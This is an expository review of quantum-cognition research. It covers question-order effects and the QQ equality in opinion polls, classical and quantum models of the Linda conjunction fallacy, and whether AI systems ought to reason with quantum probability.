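Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, tested the equality on 70 national surveys, with 651 to 3,006 people in each, and two laboratory experiments. From ten years of Pew Research Center surveys, they used all 66 available ones that varied the order of two questions, whether or not they showed an order effect. They chose the other four from earlier studies because those surveys had shown one.

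Costello and Watts reprint the main results in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*. Across the Pew surveys, the order effects were larger than chance would explain (p = 0.0004), but the differences in disagreement rates were not (p = 0.46). The surveys were large enough to reveal order effects, and the same kind of test found no sign that the equality fails, though this doesn't prove that the true differences are zero.

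A survey with almost no order effect satisfies the equality trivially, because the difference in disagreement rates cannot exceed the order effect. Wang and colleagues measure the order effect by adding the sizes of the changes in "yes to both" and "no to both", doing the same for the two mixed answers, and taking the larger total. This gives 0.15 for Clinton and Gore. In the 17 data sets where the order effect exceeded 0.10, the difference in disagreement rates stayed small. The equality also requires the two changes in each pair to cancel. Across all 72 data sets, the correlation between the two changes was −0.82, or −0.73 without the two most extreme cases.

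One well-known poll violates the equality. In 1999, Gallup asked whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. The disagreement rate was 0.34 when Rose came first and 0.19 when Jackson did. Wang and Busemeyer say their model should fail here, because the interviewers gave background on each player before asking about him. The derivation assumes that only the answer to the first question changes the state before the second. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci, 2015) does not include this poll in its list of 72 data sets.

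*Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) questions this explanation. If the background counts as part of each question, the poll asks two longer questions, and the equality should hold. Wang and Busemeyer can answer that new information changes a person's beliefs in a way that a projector does not represent. But most questions convey some information, so researchers need a clear rule for deciding, before they see the results, when this exception applies.

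### People who repeat themselves

A very simple and plausible classical process also produces the equality, which weakens the equality as evidence for quantum probability. Suppose a person says yes to A with probability a when A comes first, and yes to B with probability b when B comes first. When a question comes second, the person repeats the previous answer with probability r and otherwise answers as if the question had come first.

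The two answers can then differ only if the person doesn't repeat. When A comes first, the probability of different answers is (1 − r)[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b]. Swapping a and b gives the probability for the other order, and the swap doesn't change the value. Kang, who adapted the equality to test language models, proves that this process satisfies it exactly for every a, b and r.

This process uses ordinary probability, with no quantum rule, and also produces order effects much like Gallup's. If a is 0.5 for Clinton, b is 0.7 for Gore and r is 0.4, the probability of a yes to Clinton when his question comes second is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.58. The same calculation for Gore gives 0.62. Gallup found 0.57 for Clinton and 0.60 for Gore.

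However, the survey data are strong evidence against a fixed rate of repetition. If the rate were fixed at r, switching the question order would change the share of people who say yes to both questions by r(a − b), so order effects would be proportional to the difference between the two first-place ratings. Kang reports that Wang and colleagues checked this and found a correlation of only 0.04. The rate may instead vary from person to person. The equality would then still hold, by Kang's result on mixtures, but order effects would not have to be proportional to the difference in ratings.

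Even then, repetition would shift the two ratings by equal amounts in opposite directions, which does not always happen. In a 1996 Gallup poll, the share who thought that many or almost all white people dislike black people rose from 0.42 when that question came first to 0.54 when it came second. The share who thought that many or almost all black people dislike white people likewise rose from 0.46 to 0.56. Repetition alone cannot raise both shares, although this poll satisfied the equality.

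Whether a classical model satisfies the equality also depends on how people repeat their answers. Suppose a is 0.5 and b is 0.75, and the person repeats a yes with probability 0.1 but a no with probability 0.3. The disagreement rate is then 0.375 when A comes first and 0.425 when B does. So a classical model needs the right symmetry to satisfy the equality, which the quantum model satisfies automatically.

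Wang and colleagues called for classical explanations, and Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder (2017) responded with a class of repeat-choice models in *Classic-Probability Accounts of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects in Human Judgments*. Busemeyer and Wang (2015) report that traditional anchoring models, in which people start from their first answer and adjust it to get the second, do not account for the survey results. Kang explains that an anchoring model satisfies the equality only if its bias is equally strong in both orders.

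### Noise and priming

Costello and Watts offer a different classical explanation. They assume that people judge how likely a claim is by sampling memories and counting those that support it, and that they sometimes misread a memory. Memories that someone has just used stay active, so they are more likely to be in the next sample. If memories that favour one claim also tend to favour the other, the first answer affects the second.

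The equality holds if a yes to either question raises the probability of a yes to the other by c, and a no lowers it by c. The disagreement rate is then a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b − c in both orders. c depends on how closely the two claims are associated, which is the same in either order.

Unlike the quantum model, this account predicts that stronger associations go with larger order effects. Costello and Watts found a correlation of 0.41 between the two across Wang and colleagues' data, and 0.71 in the 17 data sets with the largest order effects. In the quantum model, the size and direction of an order effect depend on a measure of how similar the questions are, and researchers have to estimate that measure from the order effect itself.

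But the formula that Costello and Watts tested does not fit their proof of the equality. The formula assumes that hearing B first changes the probability of a yes to A by c, whatever the person said about B, which would make the disagreement rates differ by 2c(b − a). It also shifts both ratings in the same direction, but Clinton's rose and Gore's fell. Memory may still explain many order effects, but the memory account with empirical support does not quite match the one that explains the equality.

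Costello and Watts also found in experiments that people's average probability estimates nearly satisfied one classical rule, that the probabilities of A and of B add up to the same total as those of "A and B" and "A or B". The errors were between −0.07 and 0.03. But the estimates broke another classical rule, that the probabilities of "A and B" and "A and not B" add up to the probability of A. Those two estimates added up to 0.25 to 0.38 more than the estimate for A.

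Random misreading can explain both results. If a person misreads each memory with probability d, the average estimate of a true probability p is (1 − 2d)p + d. The first rule compares two estimates with two others, so the added d's cancel. The second compares two estimates with one, so one d remains. The quantum model cannot reproduce this pattern without an additional process. Quantum theorists use the model for probability estimates, including in their explanation of the conjunction fallacy, so its defenders would have difficulty arguing that it applies only to yes-or-no choices.

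### How simple can the quantum model be?

The equality holds for every model of the kind that Wang and Busemeyer describe, so it does not show which of them is correct. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues tested the simplest ones, in which every answer is a single line. After a yes to A, the state lies on A's yes line, whatever the person believed before. The probability of a yes to B is then the squared cosine of the angle between the two yes lines. That angle is the same in the other order, and the two no lines are also at that angle to each other. So four conditional probabilities should be equal. The table gives their values in the Clinton–Gore poll:

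| First answer | Same answer to the other question | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to Clinton | Yes to Gore | 0.92 |
| Yes to Gore | Yes to Clinton | 0.74 |
| No to Clinton | No to Gore | 0.62 |
| No to Gore | No to Clinton | 0.89 |

These are far from equal. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues found that 65 of the 72 data sets failed at least one of six pairwise comparisons of this kind, even after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The other seven showed no significant order effect, so a classical model would be enough for them. The simplest quantum model therefore failed in every data set with a significant order effect.

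Wang and Busemeyer had always allowed answers to correspond to planes or larger subspaces, and models of that kind do not have to pass this test. But these models have more parameters, and the equality is the only simple general test of them. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues ask researchers who propose such a model for a particular data set to specify all its parameters and test its other predictions.

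The standard quantum model also has difficulty with repeated questions. Suppose Gallup had asked about Clinton, then Gore, then Clinton again. In the 45-degree example, the model predicts that someone who first said yes to Clinton would have only a 0.5 chance of saying yes again. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, argue that people will usually repeat their earlier answer to many such questions, and that the model cannot account for both this and order effects.

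Busemeyer, who was also an author of that paper, later tested the issue with Wang. They asked 325 participants about 12 sets of issues and report in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* (2017) that answers did become uncertain after an intervening question, as the quantum model predicts. However, a classical model also allows people to change their minds, for example because they recall different memories the second time.

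Other researchers have changed the quantum model instead. *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology* (Ozawa and Khrennikov, 2019) uses a more general theory of measurement to combine order effects with repeated answers. But *Quantum-like modeling of the order effect in decision making* (Lebedev and Khrennikov, 2018) shows that general measurements do not have to satisfy the QQ equality. A model that allows all of them can describe more behaviour, but it no longer predicts the QQ equality, the result that made the original model impressive.

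### One classical distribution for both orders

A more direct test for non-classical behaviour is whether one classical distribution could describe both orders together. It would have to cover four answers, one for each question in each position. An order effect means that some people would answer differently if the question moved. The Contextuality-by-Default criterion, developed by Janne Kujala and Ehtibar Dzhafarov, allows each answer to change with position, but no more often than the shift in its rating requires. The data are contextual if no single distribution can match the results within that limit.

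Kang shows that, for two yes-or-no questions, data are contextual by this criterion only if the difference in disagreement rates is greater than the sum of the sizes of the shifts in the two ratings. Among the respondents who answered both questions, Clinton's rating shifted by 0.053 and Gore's by 0.095, a sum of 0.148. The difference in disagreement rates was only 0.003, so these data are not contextual. In the Rose–Jackson poll, the difference was 0.151 and the sum of the shifts was 0.250, so those data are not contextual either, even though they violate the equality.

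If the equality holds exactly, the difference is zero and the data cannot be contextual. A single classical distribution can therefore also describe the results that best fit the quantum model. Simple repetition also produces the equality, so it is not distinctive evidence of quantum-like structure, although *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* calls it a signature of that structure.

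The quantum model still deserves credit for the discovery, because Wang and Busemeyer used it to derive a precise prediction that held in surveys on many subjects. The classical explanations came later, and each fits some of the data poorly. Any good theory of how people answer consecutive questions has to explain why the disagreement rate is the same in either order.

We learn much less from the equality about how people represent uncertainty. Gallup did not ask anyone for a credence. Costello and Watts point out that a quantum probability in the poll model is the chance that a respondent says yes, not the respondent's own estimate of how likely Clinton is to be honest. The same answers could come from people who have precise classical credences, have imprecise ones, or form an opinion only when asked. A program with classical credences and a fixed tendency to repeat itself would also satisfy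 the equality, so satisfying it would not show that an AI agent uses quantum probability or has any reason to.

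## The Linda problem

Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared about social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave 142 students a description like this and asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the feminist bank teller.

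Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the conjunction "bank teller and feminist" cannot be more probable than "bank teller". Psychologists call the students' judgment the conjunction fallacy. Imprecise credences can explain Ellsberg's choices but not this judgment. Every distribution in a credal set makes "bank teller" at least as probable as "feminist bank teller", so the lower and upper probabilities of "bank teller" are also at least as high. Quantum probability allows the opposite ranking.

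Tversky and Kahneman thought people were judging resemblance. They asked 88 other students to rank eight statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each group. Among the three statements that matter here, 85% ranked "feminist" highest, then "feminist bank teller", then "bank teller". When other people ranked the statements by probability, the average ranks were almost the same (correlation 0.98). Advanced training made little difference to the probability rankings. The fallacy rate was 89% among undergraduates with no background in statistics and 85% among doctoral students in decision science.

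### Does "bank teller" mean "not a feminist"?

One objection is that the students understood the question differently than intended. Someone choosing between "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" may assume that "bank teller" means one who is not a feminist. Neither description then includes the other, so judging the second more likely is not a mistake.

Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out. They first had 119 students rate each statement on a nine-point scale, which gave the students less reason to read the two as alternatives. Still, 82% rated the conjunction higher. They then changed the first statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement, and the fallacy rate fell to 57% among 75 students.

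The drop suggests that some people had misread the original, but the new wording also had an effect. When separate groups rated the statements, the averages were 3.3 for "bank teller", 3.9 for the "whether or not" version and 4.5 for "feminist bank teller". The first two describe the same event, so just mentioning feminism seems to have made the statement more plausible.

Physicians made the same error about patients. They tended to rank "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" as more likely than "partial paralysis" in a woman with blood clots in the lung. Across five such cases, an average of 91% made the error. The instructions said that a patient could have several of the listed conditions, and 60 of 62 physicians said afterwards that they had read a listed symptom as one of the patient's symptoms, not the only one.

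A die-rolling game avoids both personality sketches and the word "probability". The die had four green faces and two red ones, and students could win $25 if the sequence they chose appeared in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front. The shorter sequence appears whenever the longer one does, yet 65% of the students playing for real money chose the longer.

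*Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments* (Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2024) reviews later attempts to remove the ambiguity, some of which added "bank teller and not a feminist" as a separate statement. Most of these studies still found the fallacy. Misreading therefore probably inflates the 85% figure but doesn't account for all of it.

### Judging feminism first

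Jerome Busemeyer, Emmanuel Pothos and two colleagues proposed a quantum explanation in 2011 that uses the same sequential projections as the model of opinion polls. Suppose a person's state lies at 0 degrees in a plane after they read about Linda. The line for "feminist" is at 20 degrees and the line for "bank teller" at 80 degrees.

- Judged directly, "bank teller" has probability cos² 80° = 0.03.
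- "Feminist" has probability cos² 20° = 0.88. After a yes, the state lies on the feminist line, which is 60 degrees from the bank teller line. The probability of "bank teller" is now cos² 60° = 0.25.
- The probability of "feminist, then bank teller" is 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.22.

The conjunction comes out about seven times as probable as "bank teller" alone, because thinking of Linda as a feminist turns the state towards the bank teller line, reducing the angle between them from 80 degrees to 60.

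In classical probability, the chance that Linda is a bank teller is the sum of the chances that she is a feminist bank teller and a non-feminist one. Here, the two routes have probabilities of 0.22 and 0.09, which add up to 0.31. Quantum theory gives 0.03 instead because it adds the arrows before squaring their lengths. The arrow that reaches the bank teller line through "feminist" has length 0.47, and the one through "not feminist" has length 0.30 and points the opposite way. They partly cancel, which physicists call interference, and leave an arrow of length 0.17, whose square is 0.03.

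The result depends on the order of the judgments. Judging "bank teller" first gives 0.03 × 0.25 = 0.008, and there is no fallacy. The model therefore needs an assumption about which part people consider first, and Busemeyer and his colleagues assume that people start with the more likely one.

The model also has limits that experiments can test. The probability of a conjunction is the probability of the part judged first, multiplied by a number no greater than 1, so it can never exceed the probability of that part. If people start with the more likely part, they may rank "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" but never above "feminist". The model therefore rules out a double fallacy, in which people judge the conjunction more likely than both of its parts. It also requires the probabilities of yes and no to a single question to add up to 1. If the two questions are compatible, the model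 doesn't allow even the ordinary fallacy.

The same angles also predict an error in judging "or" statements. The probability that Linda is a feminist or a bank teller is 1 minus the probability that she is neither. The more likely denial, "not a bank teller", has probability 0.97, and "not a feminist" then has probability 0.25. Multiplying these gives 0.24 for "neither", which leaves 0.76 for "feminist or bank teller". That is less than the 0.88 for "feminist" alone. People do make this error, which is called the disjunction fallacy.

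If the questions are incompatible, people asked separately about feminism and banking should also answer differently depending on which question comes first. The evidence on this is mixed. Huang and colleagues report that Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci found no such effect with some framings of the Linda problem but found it in other experiments. Yearsley and Trueblood found both large order effects and conjunction fallacies when people judged which states Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton would win.

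### Noisy counting

People with classical credences can also commit the fallacy if they make mistakes when they consult them. In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2012) explain it with a model in which people misread each memory with probability d. If a proportion P of memories truly fit an event, people on average correctly count a share (1 − d)P and wrongly count a share d(1 − P). Their average estimate is the sum, (1 − 2d)P + d, which lies between P and 0.5.

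Nobody has memories of Linda, so the person would have to count imagined cases. Suppose they imagine 100 women like her, of whom five are bank tellers and four are feminist bank tellers. With d = 0.1, the average estimates are 0.140 for "bank teller" and 0.132 for the conjunction. The averages are in the right order, but each estimate varies by about 0.03 from one count to the next. If the person counts separately for the two questions, the estimate for the conjunction is higher about 38% of the time.

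Under these assumptions, the fallacy rate stays below 50%, well short of 85%. Costello and Watts later also assumed that people make more errors with conjunctions, because combining two events gives more chances for a mistake. If d rises to 0.17 for the conjunction, its average estimate is 0.196, and the fallacy occurs about 86% of the time.

In the original model, d is the same for every event, so errors cancel in the addition rule for A, B, "A and B" and "A or B". Costello and Watts argue that this cancellation is hard to explain if people use rules of thumb such as resemblance, because separate biases would have to balance exactly. Their model also predicts that splitting an event into n mutually exclusive parts adds (n − 1)d to the total estimate, so with d = 0.1, four parts add 0.3. However, the estimates for an event and its opposite should still add to 1.

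The extra noise for conjunctions partly undoes the cancellation. If "and" and "or" have an error rate of d + e instead of d, the four estimates deviate from the addition rule by 2e × (P(A) + P(B) − 1) on average. With e = 0.07 and two events whose probabilities add up to 0.5, the average deviation is −0.07. That is just within the range of errors that Costello and Watts observed, so the data do not rule out the extra noise. But if the extra noise explains the 85%, the addition rule holds only approximately.

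Huang and colleagues also object that the model pulls every estimate towards 0.5, even for a plainly impossible event such as a flying cat made of cheese. They add that more noise lowers the estimate for a conjunction whose true probability is above 0.5, so it cannot produce the fallacy there on average. Yet Yearsley and Trueblood found fallacies in that range.

### A few imagined Lindas

*The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) also assumes that people judge probabilities from a small mental sample, but in this model they read the sample correctly. Their judgments are distorted because they sensibly correct for the sample's small size. For example, someone who imagines eight women like Linda and finds no bank tellers among them shouldn't conclude that the probability is 0, because eight cases are too few.

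The model therefore combines the sample with a prior, a belief held before sampling. If S of N imagined cases fit the event, the person reports (S + β)/(N + 2β), as if they had also seen β cases that fit and β that did not. With β = 1, finding no bank tellers among eight cases gives 1/10 = 0.10. If the person imagines only four cases for the harder question about feminist bank tellers and finds none, the answer is 1/6 = 0.17. Applying the same reasonable correction to both questions has led them to commit the fallacy. With the true proportions used above, 0.05 and 0.04, this happens in about 71% of pairs of independent samples of these sizes.

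The average report is (NP + β)/(N + 2β). This equals Costello and Watts' formula with d = β/(N + 2β), so eight cases correspond to d = 0.1 and four to about 0.17. Average estimates of single events, conjunctions and disjunctions therefore can't be used to distinguish the two models, but the models make different predictions about conditional probabilities and how widely estimates spread.

The Bayesian sampler produces the conjunction fallacy in average judgments only if it assumes that people take smaller samples for conjunctions and a new sample for each question. A person who used the same sample of imagined women for both questions could never count more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. Huang and colleagues consider it wasteful to take a new sample for each question and doubt that people do so.

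### Predicting an election

Huang and colleagues built the Quantum Sequential Sampler, a model that combines quantum probabilities with a noisy process for reporting them. They tested it on judgments about the 2020 US presidential election, collected shortly before the vote. They recruited 1,451 people online and kept 1,162 after excluding incomplete responses and failed attention checks. Each person made 78 judgments about how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win three states, either Ohio, Missouri and Michigan or Georgia, Montana and Nevada. The questions covered single states and pairs of states joined by "and", "or" or "given that". People answered on a slider from 0 to 100 that started at 50.

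The judgments were far from classical probability. Participants rated conjunctions above at least one of their parts in 59.4% of cases. In 36.7% of cases, they rated the conjunction above both parts, which is inconsistent with the 2011 quantum model. Their ratings for an event and its opposite added up to about 120 on average, although only Biden or Trump had a realistic chance of winning each state. All the earlier models, classical and quantum, predict an average of 100.

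In the new model, a person's credences follow quantum rules, with one number for the strength of the interference. In the reporting process, answers start spread evenly around the middle of the scale, then drift up or down at a rate that depends on the credence. A separate bias can push every answer upwards, which lets the model account for totals of 120. Setting the interference to zero makes the credences classical, so the same reporting process can be tested without the quantum part.

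In the table, the overall score measures how badly a model fits each person's 78 answers, with a penalty for every adjustable parameter. The last two columns give the misfit on one type of question after fitting the model to all the others. Lower is better throughout, and random guessing scores 718.4 overall.

| Model | Parameters | Overall score | Misfit on new "and" questions | Misfit on new "or" questions |
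|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum Sequential Sampler | 10 | 616.5 | 183.8 | 209.6 |
| Same model without interference | 9 | 618.3 | 185.8 | 217.0 |
| Bayesian sampler | 9 | 662.9 | 231.2 | 204.7 |

The quantum model beat the Bayesian sampler by 46.4 points overall and scored better for 66% of the participants. But the version with classical credences accounts for 44.6 of those points, so about 96% of the improvement comes from the reporting process, which uses ordinary probability. The quantum part adds 1.8 points. The Bayesian sampler was also slightly better at predicting answers to the unseen "or" questions.

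The comparison was a little unfair to the Bayesian sampler. The original model allows only a few possible answers from a small sample, so a single answer in between would make the fit infinitely bad. Huang and colleagues fixed this by changing the model so that people report a random draw from their updated belief instead of its average. This adds noise that Zhu and colleagues did not propose and that may have worsened the fit. On Zhu and colleagues' own data about weather events, the two models scored nearly the same, with 1,607 for the Bayesian sampler and 1,610 for the quantum model. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may treat familiar questions about the weather as compatible.

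They also checked 18 combinations of judgments that should equal zero in classical probability, and 14 clearly did not. The four that roughly held included the addition rule and the rule that P(A|B)P(B) = P(B|A)P(A). The quantum model generally came closer to the observed values than the Bayesian sampler did.

### People who stop to think

The participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three arithmetic questions with tempting wrong answers. Those who got more right committed fewer conjunction fallacies. *Cognitive reflection and Normality Identities* (Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the models could predict how judgments change with the test score, this time including probability plus noise.

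Two states can go to two candidates in four ways, so the probabilities of the four outcomes should add up to 100%. People's totals were much higher, but they fell by 26.6 points for each additional correct answer on the test. The quantum model predicted a fall of 23.2 points, the probability plus noise model 10.8, and the Bayesian sampler 6.5. This was one of 16 sums that should equal 100%, and the quantum model had the closest average on all of them.

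One of these sums is especially hard to explain by noise alone. It adds the judged probability of "A or B" to the probability of neither, calculated by multiplying the probability of not-B by the probability of not-A given not-B. Both classical models predict that this sum is below 100% and rises towards it as people become more reflective. In the data, the sum fell as test scores rose and went below 100%, so among the most reflective people it moved away from the correct total. The quantum model reproduced the fall, but Huang and colleagues do not know why.

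The quantum model failed on the addition rule. It predicted an error that changes with test score, but people satisfied the rule about equally well whatever their score, as both classical models predict. Huang and colleagues think the likely cause is the model's assumption that people consider the more likely part first, which prevents the interference in "and" and "or" judgments from cancelling. This failure concerns the quantum part of the model, but the model's successes are harder to credit to that part, because the follow-up did not include the version with classical credences. That version has the same upward bias, and this bias raises the predicted totals above 100%.

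### Belief or report?

The strongest evidence for the quantum part comes from individual participants. Adding interference significantly improved the fit for 576 of the 1,162 people, whereas chance alone would produce about 58. It still improved the fit for 95 people under a much stricter threshold. Many people's answers therefore have a pattern that classical credences and this reporting process do not capture.

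Still, the classical version of the new model had no parameter specifically for conjunctions. Costello and Watts's model adds extra noise for conjunctions, and Zhu and colleagues' model uses smaller samples for them, but nobody has added either feature to the classical version. Until someone does, the result shows only that conjunctions need special treatment and that interference is one way to provide it.

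Alternatively, the question may affect which cases people imagine. Someone who hears only "bank teller" may picture typical Lindas, of whom 3% work in a bank. Someone who hears "feminist bank teller" may first picture feminist Lindas, 88% of the total, and then easily imagine a quarter of them working in a bank. The resulting probabilities are 0.03 and 0.22, the same as in the quantum example. Each imagined sample obeys classical probability, and the fallacy arises because the person doesn't notice that the sample has changed.

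A defender of the quantum model can object that this story fits any two numbers, while in the quantum model the angles that give 0.03 and 0.22 also fix the probability of "feminist or bank teller". That would be a good reason to prefer the quantum model if its restrictions held up, but many failed in the election data. If the model represents each answer by a single line, the probability of A given B must equal that of B given A. The judgments supported this for only 6 of 24 pairs. Double fallacies, which the model rules out, were common. For many participants, the best fit also needed a more general kind of quantum measurement, which allows violations of the QQ equality that made the polling model impressive.

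The quantum approach has the advantage of breadth. *An overview of the quantum cognition research programme* (Huang, Epping and colleagues, 2025) reviews quantum models of conjunctions, order effects, similarity judgments and concept combination. One set of rules for all of these would be worth having even if a special-purpose model fitted each one slightly better. But those rules would describe how people arrive at answers, and the election data show that an answer can be far from a credence. If ratings of 60 for both candidates were credences, they would break the quantum rules as well as the classical ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that a Trump supporter might expect Biden to win Michigan and still be reluctant to give Trump a low number.

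People also commit the fallacy when asked to bet, so the way they talk doesn't fully explain it. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 60 students which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% picked the feminist bank teller, even though a bet on "bank teller" would win whenever that one did. That bet was hypothetical, but most students made the same kind of mistake with real money in the dice game.

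People's beliefs look more classical after reflection. Franca Agnoli and David Krantz reported in 1989 that brief training in set diagrams makes the fallacy less common but does not eliminate it. A diagram with a circle of feminist bank tellers inside the circle of bank tellers adds no information about Linda. If the higher number for the conjunction were a settled belief about her, the diagram would give people no reason to change it. Tversky and Kahneman's physicians were surprised and dismayed when they saw their errors, and one student who accepted the rule explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." On the rating scale, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses committed the fallacy, compared with 82% of undergraduates.

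A quantum theorist can say that the training makes the two questions compatible, so the person now has a joint distribution for them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the theory cannot yet predict which questions will be compatible before someone tests them. They also associate quantum probability with quick, intuitive judgment and classical probability with careful analysis, and they treat the classical rules as the standard of rationality in most cases. In their view, people would always follow those rules if they could, and quantum probability is a simplification they use when they cannot.

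## Quantum probability as a design for machines

Some researchers want AI systems to reason with quantum probability because people's judgments seem to follow it. They expect such systems to handle context more like people do and to help people better. This doesn't require a quantum computer, since any computer can calculate with vectors and projections.

### What the advocates would build

*Natural Versus Artificial Intelligence in the Light of Quantum-Like Cognition* (Khrennikov, 2026) proposes "quantum-like AI", software for ordinary computers that would run robots and avatars. Such a robot would store its beliefs as an arrow or a mixture of arrows and update them by projection or a more general quantum measurement. It would also use quantum logic, which drops the rule that "A and (B or C)" is equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and C)". The paper sets out a research programme and reports no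 experiment of its own. Its evidence is the psychological work on order effects and conjunctions.

A reviewer objected that AI should improve on human decisions, so there is little point in reproducing behaviour that is irrational by classical standards. Khrennikov replied that the classical standard is too narrow and that the next generation of AI should follow "quantum rationality". This reply needs a separate argument that order-dependent beliefs are rational, because people can hold such beliefs and still be mistaken.

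Bagarello, Gargano and Khrennikova (2025), in *From Classical Rationality to Contextual Reasoning*, propose neural networks based on quantum logic for trading, managing portfolios and giving automated financial advice. These networks would form expectations as investors supposedly do, by judging one asset after another. They illustrate this with formulas but do not test the formulas on investors. They also cite other groups' results, including one in which a network built partly from quantum circuits forecast Chinese stock indices better than classical networks did. That result concerns quantum circuits as a way of computing, which a network can use without having order-dependent beliefs. Bagarello and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether AI should correct investors' non-classical reasoning.

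An adviser of this kind could misjudge the risk of owning two assets together. Suppose it gives asset A a 0.2 probability of falling in price and asset B a 0.1 probability, and represents the two falls by lines at 45 degrees to each other. The probability that both fall is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 if the adviser considers A first, but 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 if it considers B first. The risk of owning both assets depends heavily on this probability, but the order in which the adviser considers them does not affect whether their prices fall.

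*Quantum Cognition* (Farahmand, 2023) recommends quantum probability for machines that think, learn and create as people do, and for in-memory computing, in which chips do calculations where the data are stored. One example is a version of the Linda problem. Bob is suspected of an attack typical of a hacking group, and people may think he is more likely to be a skilled hacker who belongs to the group than to be a skilled hacker. In another example, someone's answer to "Are you going to Florida?" may change if they are first asked whether they have heard about a storm there.

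Neither example is a reason to build a quantum machine. An automated investigator that made this judgment about Bob would be wrong, and a classical agent would also change its travel plans after learning of a storm. The argument about chips is that they and quantum probability both work with vectors, but ordinary neural networks do too.

### Escaping a Dutch book

The strongest argument that quantum beliefs can be rational comes from Pothos, Busemeyer and colleagues (2017), in *The rational status of quantum cognition*. They go through the conditions that betting prices must meet to avoid a sure loss and show that quantum probabilities meet each one:

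- A quantum probability is a squared length, so it is never negative.
- Projecting the arrow onto the whole space leaves it unchanged, so a certain event has probability 1.
- The subspaces for mutually exclusive answers are at right angles, so their probabilities add up, by Pythagoras' theorem.
- The probability of B after a yes to A is the probability of "A, then B" divided by the probability of A, which is the correct price for a bet on B that is cancelled if A is false.

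For any fixed sequence of questions, a quantum agent therefore has ordinary classical probabilities. The danger comes from comparing different sequences. In the earlier Linda example, "bank teller" had probability 0.03 when judged directly, while "feminist, then bank teller" had 0.22. A bookmaker could buy a ticket on "bank teller" from the agent for 0.03 and sell it a ticket on the conjunction for 0.22. The agent has then paid 0.19 more than it received. It can never recover the money, because whenever its conjunction ticket wins, the bookmaker's "bank teller" ticket wins too.

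Pothos and colleagues avoid this loss by treating "bank teller" on its own and "bank teller" in the context of feminism as different claims. Each context gets its own classical space of possibilities. The agent's loss is then no longer certain, because its ticket on the conjunction can win while the bookmaker's loses, which would leave the agent 0.81 ahead.

This only works if the two tickets can pay out differently. A public record would show whether Linda is a bank teller, whatever anyone had asked about her before. Pothos and colleagues accept this and class the usual Linda judgment as an error, along with the judgment that a Scandinavian is more likely to have both blond hair and blue eyes than to have blond hair.

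They also tested whether people treat the two bank-teller questions as different. Some participants saw the question of how many of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers on its own screen, while others saw it alongside questions about feminists and feminist bank tellers. The typical estimate was about 9 in the first group and about 11 in the second, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.043). Pothos and colleagues call this result suggestive, but people who saw all three questions together could also have raised their bank-teller estimate to fit their estimate for the conjunction.

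Their defence is more convincing when context changes the facts or the meaning of a question. One example is a baby, Eve, who sleeps on her front 90% of the time. If her parents check on her at 10 pm, she wakes and moves around before going back to sleep. Suppose she is then equally likely to settle on her front or her back. Without a check, the probability that she is on her back at 11 is 0.10. With a check, the probability that she is on her front at 10 and on her back at 11 is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The conjunction with a check is rightly more probable than "on her back at 11" without one, because the check disturbs her.

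In another example, a student's pet fish and grandfather are both called Bubbles. When his father asks how likely Bubbles is to have a heart attack, the student thinks of the fish. If his father had first asked whether Bubbles would go to the supermarket, the student would have realized that he meant the grandfather.

A classical agent can handle both cases. It can include the parents' check in its space of possibilities and give the fish and the grandfather different names. The Dutch book defence would also protect some strange beliefs. An agent could give a claim probability 0.9 on Mondays and 0.1 on Tuesdays, and avoid a sure loss by insisting that these were different claims. So the defence shows that quantum beliefs can be coherent, but gives no reason to prefer them to classical ones.

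### What the quantum form adds

*Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* proves that essentially any data on answers given in sequence have a classical model, as long as the model allows answering a question to change the agent's state. Order effects rule out only the classical models in which answering leaves the state unchanged. This result contradicts Khrennikov's claim that classical probability cannot represent order effects.

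Pothos and colleagues answer that the quantum rules restrict how different contexts can be related, whereas the classical rewriting is usually made after the results are known. As in the Linda example, the angles that produce one effect also determine others, which makes the theory easier to test on people. But for a machine's own beliefs, such restrictions help only if they hold in the world.

Eve does not have to obey these restrictions. After a check, she has two ways to be on her back at 11: she was on her front at 10 (probability 0.45) or already on her back (0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05). In a quantum model with projections, the probability without a check comes from adding the arrows for these two routes. The lowest probability this allows is (√0.45 − √0.05)² = 0.20, when the arrows point in opposite directions. The true probability without a check is 0.10, so no model of this kind can fit these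 numbers, however many dimensions it has. A classical agent can fit them by storing one probability for each case. More general quantum measurements can fit them too, but only by giving up the restrictions.

Another possible benefit is that quantum models can be smaller. Pothos and colleagues suggest that people may use quantum representations as shortcuts because these typically need fewer dimensions. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations of answers, so a full classical distribution needs 1,023 numbers, while a quantum model in a plane needs only ten angles, one for each question. But classical programs rarely store the full distribution. If each answer depends directly only on the one before, 19 numbers are enough.

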